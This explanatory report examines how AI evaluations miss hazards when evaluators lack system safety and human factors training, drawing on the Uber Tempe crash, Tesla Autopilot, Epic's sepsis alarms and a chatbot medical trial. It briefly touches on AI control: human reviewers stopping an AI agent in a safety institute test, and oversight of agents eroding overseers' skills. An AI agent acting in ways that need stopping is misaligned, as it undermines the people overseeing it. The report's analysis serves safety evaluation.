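# What goes wrong when AI evaluators lack system safety or human factors training

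## What AI evaluators do and which safety expertise they may lack

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or whether it is safe to use. Evaluators are the people who design, run or judge these tests. They may work for the company that built the system, a university, a specialist contractor or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review, companies and governments base decisions about releasing a model partly on evaluation results. A danger that evaluators overlook can therefore reach the public even when the model scores well.

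AI evaluators usually come from machine learning, and some come from computer security. Engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants also draw on two older disciplines, system safety and human factors. System safety treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and organisations. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and of how to design for them. Whether AI evaluators miss dangers because they lack this training has to be judged case by case.

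### Kinds of evaluation

The most common kind of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which a model is scored. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto method of AI evaluation in *Reality Check*. Most benchmarks for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) give the model one question and score one reply, often using a second language model to do the scoring. Evaluators can run the same test on many models and rank them, but they learn little about how people interpret the answers and act on them, which Schwartz and colleagues consider arguably the method's biggest weakness.

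In a red-team exercise, people or other AI systems act as adversaries and look for ways to make the system being tested misbehave. Red-teamers can change their approach as they learn, so they find problems that a fixed set of questions would miss. But the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

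In a study with human users, researchers recruit people, give them a task and measure how well they do with the AI's help, ideally against a group working without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes this from hiring people to rate a model's answers. It describes raters who mark outputs for harmfulness or truthfulness as measuring instruments, and notes that their ratings cannot show how someone with a harmful aim would use or adapt what the model produced.

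A field trial tests the system in a real setting, such as a hospital ward, a call centre or a public road. Evaluators see things there that no laboratory reproduces, but people nearby are at risk during the trial.

Evaluators have used some of these methods more than others. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite a survey which found that, by December 2023, less than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people and AI interact, and less than 10% considered the wider context. These figures are three years old and may well have risen since.

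The same paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and several universities, makes the fullest case for turning AI testing into its own science, and it draws three lessons from older fields. The first is to measure real-world effects both before and after release. US health authorities run a database of suspected vaccine side effects, and reports to it helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. The second lesson is to keep revising what is measured. Car safety work focused first on driver error, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists as well. The third is to fund institutions, because good testing costs money. Running HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access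 fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

Weidinger and colleagues think the methods of other fields will need adapting. Unlike a brake, which has one job, a generative model is deliberately left open to many uses, so it is hard to say what to measure. The same input can also produce different outputs, and a person may talk to a chatbot for months, with effects that would not show up in a short test. Weidinger and colleagues mostly propose methods and institutions and say little about what an individual evaluator should know, though they observe that other fields divide evaluation among more kinds of people with a wider range of skills.

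### Who the evaluators are

There is little direct evidence on evaluators' training, and most of it concerns red-teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people in eight countries who red-team large language models. All 22 had a background in computer science. Fourteen described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, seven focused on safety or security, and four named machine learning or reinforcement learning. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so teams at the big AI companies could have different backgrounds.

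*Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with a wider mix of 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China: in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers, product managers, university researchers, and one specialist in risk and crisis management. The researchers left out two people who tested AI in automated textile factories, because those two were looking for faulty cloth rather than harmful content. This was reasonable for the study's purpose, but it suggests that people in the field may understand the job narrowly, as a search for harmful things a model might write.

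The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an unusually full list of the fields OpenAI's outside testers came from. The list includes many fields outside machine learning, such as chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, economics, law, education and healthcare. It also includes human-computer interaction, which is closely related to human factors. It does not include system safety, and OpenAI acknowledged that its selection process favoured people with certain educational and professional backgrounds.

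### System safety

A system safety engineer first asks how the whole system could cause harm, even if every part works. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2016) adapts ideas that aerospace engineers pioneered in the 1950s to systems that rely heavily on software. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its legs during descent, the movement produced a spurious signal, which was normal for that design. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, causing the spacecraft to crash. The legs and software had both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

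The basic concept is the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm when conditions around it are unfavourable. A car travelling two metres behind a lorry on a motorway is in such a state, even though nobody will be hurt unless the lorry brakes. The definition in *Engineering a Safer World* excludes states that the system must be in to do its work. In air traffic control, planes have to be in the sky, so the hazard is two planes flying closer than the minimum separation. What counts as a hazard also depends on where the analyst draws the edge of the system. An evaluator who draws it around the model alone treats a user who misreads an answer as one of the surrounding conditions rather than part of the system.

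Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards and their possible causes, done before a system operates. Leveson describes it as "investigating an accident before it occurs". Parents do a rough version when a baby starts to crawl. They decide what must never happen, such as the child reaching an open stairway, and then work out how it could happen, for example when a visitor doesn't know about the stair gate. Engineers have formal methods for this, such as Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions among people, software and organisations.

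AI researchers have made little use of such methods, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) acknowledges that AI companies may worry about lacking suitable staff, but argues that people can learn the method on existing courses and companies can bring in experts. If that is right, the lack of expertise would be fairly cheap to fix.

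### Human factors

A human factors specialist wants to know how people will use a system over time, since their behavior usually changes as they get used to it. The founding text is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She looked at industrial plants where designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to do the remaining tasks and watch the machine. Operators' skills fade from lack of use, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and more skill than normal is needed. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that overseeing AI agents, programs that carry out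 long tasks largely on their own, wears down the abilities that oversight needs.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people's use of automation can go wrong. Misuse is relying on a machine too much. Disuse is ignoring or switching off a useful machine, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the remaining humans will perform.

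Automation complacency and automation bias are two forms of over-reliance. In automation complacency, people gradually monitor a usually reliable automated system less. For example, a driver whose car has a reliable blind-spot light stops looking over her shoulder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign, or to miss what the machine does not flag.

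The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice. It also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. These findings contradict an evaluator's assumption that users will check an AI's output because a notice tells them to. At a 2024 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University voiced the concern that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate.

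### Security

Security specialists start by asking who would attack a system and how those attackers would adapt to its defences. They record the answers in a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. Anyone who locks up a bicycle has a threat model in mind. A thin cable will stop a passer-by who wants a free ride home, but a thief with bolt cutters calls for a heavier lock, and may then take the front wheel instead.

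AI evaluators have more expertise in security than in the other two disciplines. Seven of the 22 red-teamers in the 2026 interviews focused on safety or security, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names Meta and Anthropic among the developers that use threat modelling. Evaluators will therefore seldom lack security expertise completely. More often, there will be a threat model that the test did not follow, for instance because it gave attackers only one attempt.

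Security and system safety share the idea of defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause harm. The report's example is infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each work imperfectly but together reduce the risk considerably. The requirement that safeguards be independent is demanding. A second lock, for example, adds no protection against a burglar with a copied key if the same key opens both locks.

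### A model that passes and a system that fails

Suppose a food company employs an inspector to check its labels for missing allergy warnings. She catches 90 out of every 100 faulty labels. The company tests an AI model, which catches 85. If the two make their mistakes independently, only one or two faulty labels in 100 should get past both, so the company installs the model.

That is what happens for a few weeks. Then the inspector, who has other work to do and has seen the model perform well, starts reading only the labels it flags. Now 15 in 100 get through, up from 10 before the company bought the model. The model still catches 85, so testing it on its own would give the same good result as before and miss the change in the inspector's behavior. A human factors specialist would have expected that change. A system safety engineer would have listed "unflagged label goes unread" as a hazard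 before installation, and a security specialist might have wondered whether a careless supplier could learn which wordings the model lets through.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions can be put to any evaluation that missed something:

1. What did the evaluators test?
2. What did they miss?
3. Which routine step in system safety, human factors or security would have raised the matter?
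4. Does the record show that nobody took that step?

In the label example, the company tested the model's accuracy but missed the change in the inspector's habits. A trial with the inspector over a couple of months would probably have revealed it. The word "routine" in the third question guards against hindsight. After an accident, almost anyone can think of a check that would have prevented it, so the step must be one that a practitioner would have taken without knowing the outcome.

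The fourth question is the hardest to answer because companies rarely publish the documents it requires. Incident reports seldom record what the evaluators had studied or where they had worked. Disclosure is patchy even for planned exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no standards for reporting the details of red-teaming, though organisations that hired crowdworkers usually stated what they had paid. Researchers reviewing past exercises have to rely on broad labels. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts participants into expert red-teamers, domain experts, crowdworkers and the general public, so a chemist and a safety engineer could both count as domain experts. When people attribute a missed hazard to missing expertise, they are therefore often inferring it from the miss itself, which a tight deadline or a simple mistake could also explain.

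## Uber's 2018 test-car crash and the human supervisor

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the software and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

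The drive was part of a field trial. Uber kept 40 of these cars in Tempe to test the software on real streets and collect data to improve it, and its fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. The evaluators were Uber's own staff, in a division of more than 1,000 people called the Advanced Technologies Group. They tested how well the software could drive but gave much less attention to how well the person behind the wheel could catch its mistakes.

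### The last six seconds

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but the software kept changing its label for her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console, where she has put her phone |
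| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; the label changes to "other", meaning unknown |
| 4.2 | The label changes back to "vehicle" |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
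| 1.2 | "Bicycle" again, fully in the car's lane; the software registers an emergency but holds off braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The labels mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as a bicycle travelling along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and started again, which made it hard to determine which way Herzberg was moving. Its predictions alternated between her staying where she was and moving along the next lane.

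Uber's designers had also made no allowance for jaywalking, so the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's trainers taught operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they met real ones during tests. This knowledge seems to have stayed with the trainers. In a hazard analysis, engineers would have written down "pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" and asked what the software, the brakes and the operator would each do about it.

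After the software detected an emergency, it did not brake for one second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe, so Uber relied most on the operator in these cases.

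Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not choose between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, with no help from the driver. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also staged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

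### The operator as the main safeguard

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel, and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop in the passenger seat. Uber then installed a simpler tablet that the driver could tap, and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

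The NTSB accepted that the tablet made note-taking easier. But the driver, now alone, had more to do and occasionally had to look away from the road to do it. There was also no longer a colleague in the next seat to help watch the road and remind the driver of their responsibilities. A colleague's presence would also make it harder for the driver to watch a television show.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, so Uber could have checked whether operators were watching the road. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The operator in the Tempe crash was not among them, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings. At the end of 2017, Uber had rewarded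 her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which don't show how well an operator watches the road.

Those 18 cases were a warning about the test itself. A human factors specialist would routinely have asked how long anyone can stay attentive while watching a car that almost never needs help, and would have wanted supervisors to check recordings at random.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also had to act as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency.

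This is good evidence that Uber lacked the expertise. It is weaker evidence that the missing expertise caused the crash, because Uber removed the second operator to test more cars, and managers who wanted more testing might have overruled a safety engineer. Uber had also given some thought to keeping operators alert, which was part of why it told them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

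Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018. By the time of the NTSB's report, it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It had put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked without the earlier delay, even when braking could only soften an impact.

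Uber also changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking should take priority, so that the factory system could stay on. This took about nine months, which suggests that Uber could have solved the problem before testing on public roads. Uber set up a separate safety department and hired experienced safety managers, including one from aviation. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

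### Why people stop watching a machine that works

People find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never happens. If a car makes a mistake every few minutes, the operator expects the next one and gets regular practice at catching it. When mistakes come once a month, the operator watches the road and almost never finds anything to correct, so a phone easily becomes more interesting. The Tempe operator had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving.

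The NTSB cites research from several fields. In one of the best-known experiments, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, volunteers in a simulated cockpit did two tasks by hand while automation did a third, watching the gauges for faults. The volunteers were supposed to notice when the automation missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at this if the automation's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When watching the automation was their only task, they caught its failures efficiently. This suggests that Uber made failures harder to notice when it switched to one operator, who had to watch the road and also take notes.

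The NTSB also cites earlier work by Davies and Parasuraman, which found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Similar evidence comes from air traffic control and accidents. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts because its GPS had lost its signal more than a day earlier and the officers kept trusting the position it showed.

This does not make human supervisors useless. Human reviewers did stop an AI agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. But an evaluator cannot treat the supervisor's performance as fixed while the machine improves. For a system with one human safeguard, a rough calculation is:

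accident rate = rate of dangerous system failures × chance that the human misses one

Suppose a company tests three versions of a self-driving car, and every dangerous failure that the operator misses leads to an accident. These numbers are invented:

| Version | Dangerous failures per 100,000 miles | Chance the operator misses one | Accidents per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1% | 1 |
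| Second | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Third | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The second version fails a tenth as often as the first but has more accidents, because the operator is 15 times as likely to miss a failure. An evaluator who assumed that the operator would still miss only 1% of failures would have predicted 0.1 accidents per 100,000 miles, but the true figure is 1.5.

The third version is safer than both. But although it fails only a hundredth as often as the first version, it still has half as many accidents. An operator can't miss more than 100% of failures, so a machine that fails rarely enough will be safe even if its operator is asleep. The dangerous period comes before that, when the machine still needs a supervisor but works well enough that the supervisor gets bored.

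To fill in the middle column, the company would have to test the operators. It could have them drive on a closed course for some hours, stage a failure without warning, and record how many react in time. Counting takeovers on the road isn't enough, because the count leaves out failures the operators never noticed. The same applies to other jobs in which a person checks a machine, such as a doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis.

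Adding a second person would help less than one would expect from multiplying the two people's chances of missing a hazard, because those chances would not be independent. Each may relax because the other is there, and the same uneventful miles may make both less attentive.

### The case against the operator

A simpler explanation of the crash is that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, wasn't doing her job. Her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, although she knew Uber banned phones. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she hadn't been using it. In the dashboard video, Herzberg seems to appear from the dark only two seconds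 before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night could see much further than the video suggests. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

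The NTSB partly agreed. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The Board approved this finding 3-0, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, nevertheless called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The website Visual Expert criticizes the Board for blaming Vasquez despite its own evidence about complacency.

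It is hard to call her behavior complacency, because she began streaming before the car reached a public road and so did not simply become inattentive during the trip. But she may have become complacent over months of uneventful trips, as the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, believed. He thought that Uber's managers had become complacent too, and had removed the second person because everything was going so well.

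But someone planning a road test does not need to settle how much blame she deserves. Uber had caught 18 operators using phones even though it checked only occasionally, so it had reason to expect more cases. A colleague in the next seat, an alarm that went off when she looked away, or Volvo's own automatic braking might have saved Herzberg even with a careless operator.

### Tesla's Autopilot and its drivers

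US regulators and courts have examined the same problem in cars that the public drives. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and published its findings in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

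In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Investigators had enough data on 109 of these to work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 it would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

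These figures cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who saw the hazard and stopped. They cannot show how common inattention is, or whether Autopilot crashes more often than people driving unaided. NHTSA acknowledged that the true crash rate was uncertain, partly because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices.

Most importantly for evaluators, these drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention, which drivers could satisfy without being ready to brake. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering and then switched its steering off, whereas rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do.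 Tesla's advertising may have contributed to this gap. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 commercial that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The footage later turned out to have been staged.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls and warnings through a software update. Four months later the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, and part of the fix was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. By January 2026 almost 99% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not measure how closely their drivers watch the road.

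Fatal crashes have continued. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal records that list Autopilot, or Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, as engaged. Heavy redactions make it hard for outsiders to learn much from these records, and engagement alone does not prove that the system was responsible. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before hitting a house and killing a woman inside.

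The leading court case concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was using Autopilot and had bent down to look for a phone he had dropped when his Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, and a federal judge refused to overturn it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

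The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that jurors found McGee primarily responsible, and argues that the $200 million in punitive damages therefore has no legal basis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla's appeal, says the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. The appeal was still pending in summer 2026. For now, the court has treated the driver's carelessness and the company's failure to plan for it as compatible findings, much as the NTSB did in Tempe.

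### Safety monitors in robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Some supervision is now remote. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports a crash that Tesla classified in its filings as a remote operator collision. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in crash reports published that autumn, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*.

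On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can take over as Uber's operator was supposed to. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* that the regulator was in contact with Tesla.

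Removing the person from the car makes sense if the software no longer needs a human supervisor. If a remote operator is still the safeguard, that operator can lose attention just as someone in the car can, and also has to understand the scene through a screen and rely on a data connection. An evaluator would need to know how many cars each operator watches and how often operators miss failures that testers have staged.

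## Medical AI that did well in tests and worse with its users

A person supervising a self-driving car may stop paying attention because the car so rarely needs help. Nurses can come to ignore a medical alarm that keeps going off when nothing is wrong. A patient who asks a chatbot about her symptoms may leave out the most important one. An evaluator who tests the AI without its users will not see these problems.

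### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the risk passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

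Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital, and found an AUC of 0.63. The alarm flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Patients whom the model caught and clinicians had missed made up only 7% of sepsis cases, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

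Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms, but an alert is not much use if it arrives when a clinician is already acting.

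In later work, Michigan researchers gave Epic's sepsis model only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and it did no better than chance (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)). One of the model's inputs was whether the patient was on antibiotics, so its predictions may have partly reflected doctors' suspicions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found poor results in two county emergency departments. In reply to the 2021 study, Epic said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital has to do before switching the model on.

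A human factors specialist would have asked early on what the doctor or nurse already knows when the alarm sounds, and what they should do differently because of it. The Michigan studies don't show whether anyone at Epic asked this. Hospitals contributed too, since many install such tools without checking them on their own patients. If the developer expects the hospital to tune and test the model, and the hospital assumes the developer has done so, nobody may do it. System safety engineers look for such gaps between organisations.

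### How many of the alarms are false

The AUC doesn't tell a hospital how many false alarms its staff will have to answer. That depends on three other numbers. Prevalence is the share of hospital stays in which the patient has sepsis. In the Michigan data it was 6.6%, or 2,552 cases, a count given by McKnight's Senior Living. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the alarm catches, here 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alarm stays silent, which was 83% according to Patient Safety Solutions. For every 1,000 hospital stays, this gives:

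| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| All stays | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff therefore get about seven false alarms for each true one. The general formula is:

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity)

The alarm goes off for 17% of patients without sepsis, and because they outnumber patients with sepsis 14 to 1, most alarms are false. In a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis, the same alarm would produce about 25 false alarms for each true one.

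This calculation counts each patient once, however often the alarm goes off. Staff who respond to every alert do much more work to find each true case. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for the disease, reports about 109 alerts per true case for Epic's first model.

Alarm fatigue means that staff have heard so many false alarms that they respond slowly or not at all. It is a form of what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, and it is fairly reasonable in a nurse who has other patients to see and knows that the last seven alarms were false. But if staff act on only half the alarms, chosen more or less at random, the hospital will catch about 17% of sepsis cases through the alarms, even though a test of the model would still show a sensitivity of 33%.

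The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. A hospital may therefore find alerts tolerable in February but too disruptive by April, even if the software hasn't changed.

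The arithmetic is simple, and doctors learn it in medical school. If Epic or its customers failed to do it, a lack of human factors training doesn't explain the failure very well. Such training would help more with the next step, finding out how nurses on a busy ward respond to seven false alarms.

### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that was meant to fix the earlier problems and that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. For each system, they set the alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last column below is calculated from their figures for the share of alarms that were true.

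| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 3 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 3 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 4 |

The old model's AUC at the same four sites was 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one beat it at all of them on every measure. Epic's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86, also held up this time. But MetroHealth, which had the best AUC, had more false alarms per true one than Oregon, because fewer of its patients had sepsis.

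The burden looks heavier when counted by alerts instead of patients. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The model's AUC was also lower, at 0.75 to 0.85, when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that many researchers nevertheless judge such models patient by patient, and it describes most published tests of them as incomplete.

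The four-system study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also wasn't designed to find out whether fewer patients died. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

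### A trial of chatbots with 1,298 people

Language models now pass medical licensing exams, and one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether people make better medical decisions with a chatbot's help. It appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

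The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

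The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

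The large fall from 94.9% to 34.5% was in naming a condition. A sick person's most important decision, though, is whether to go to hospital, and the models were not very good at judging this even on their own. The chatbots seem to have made little difference to people's decisions.

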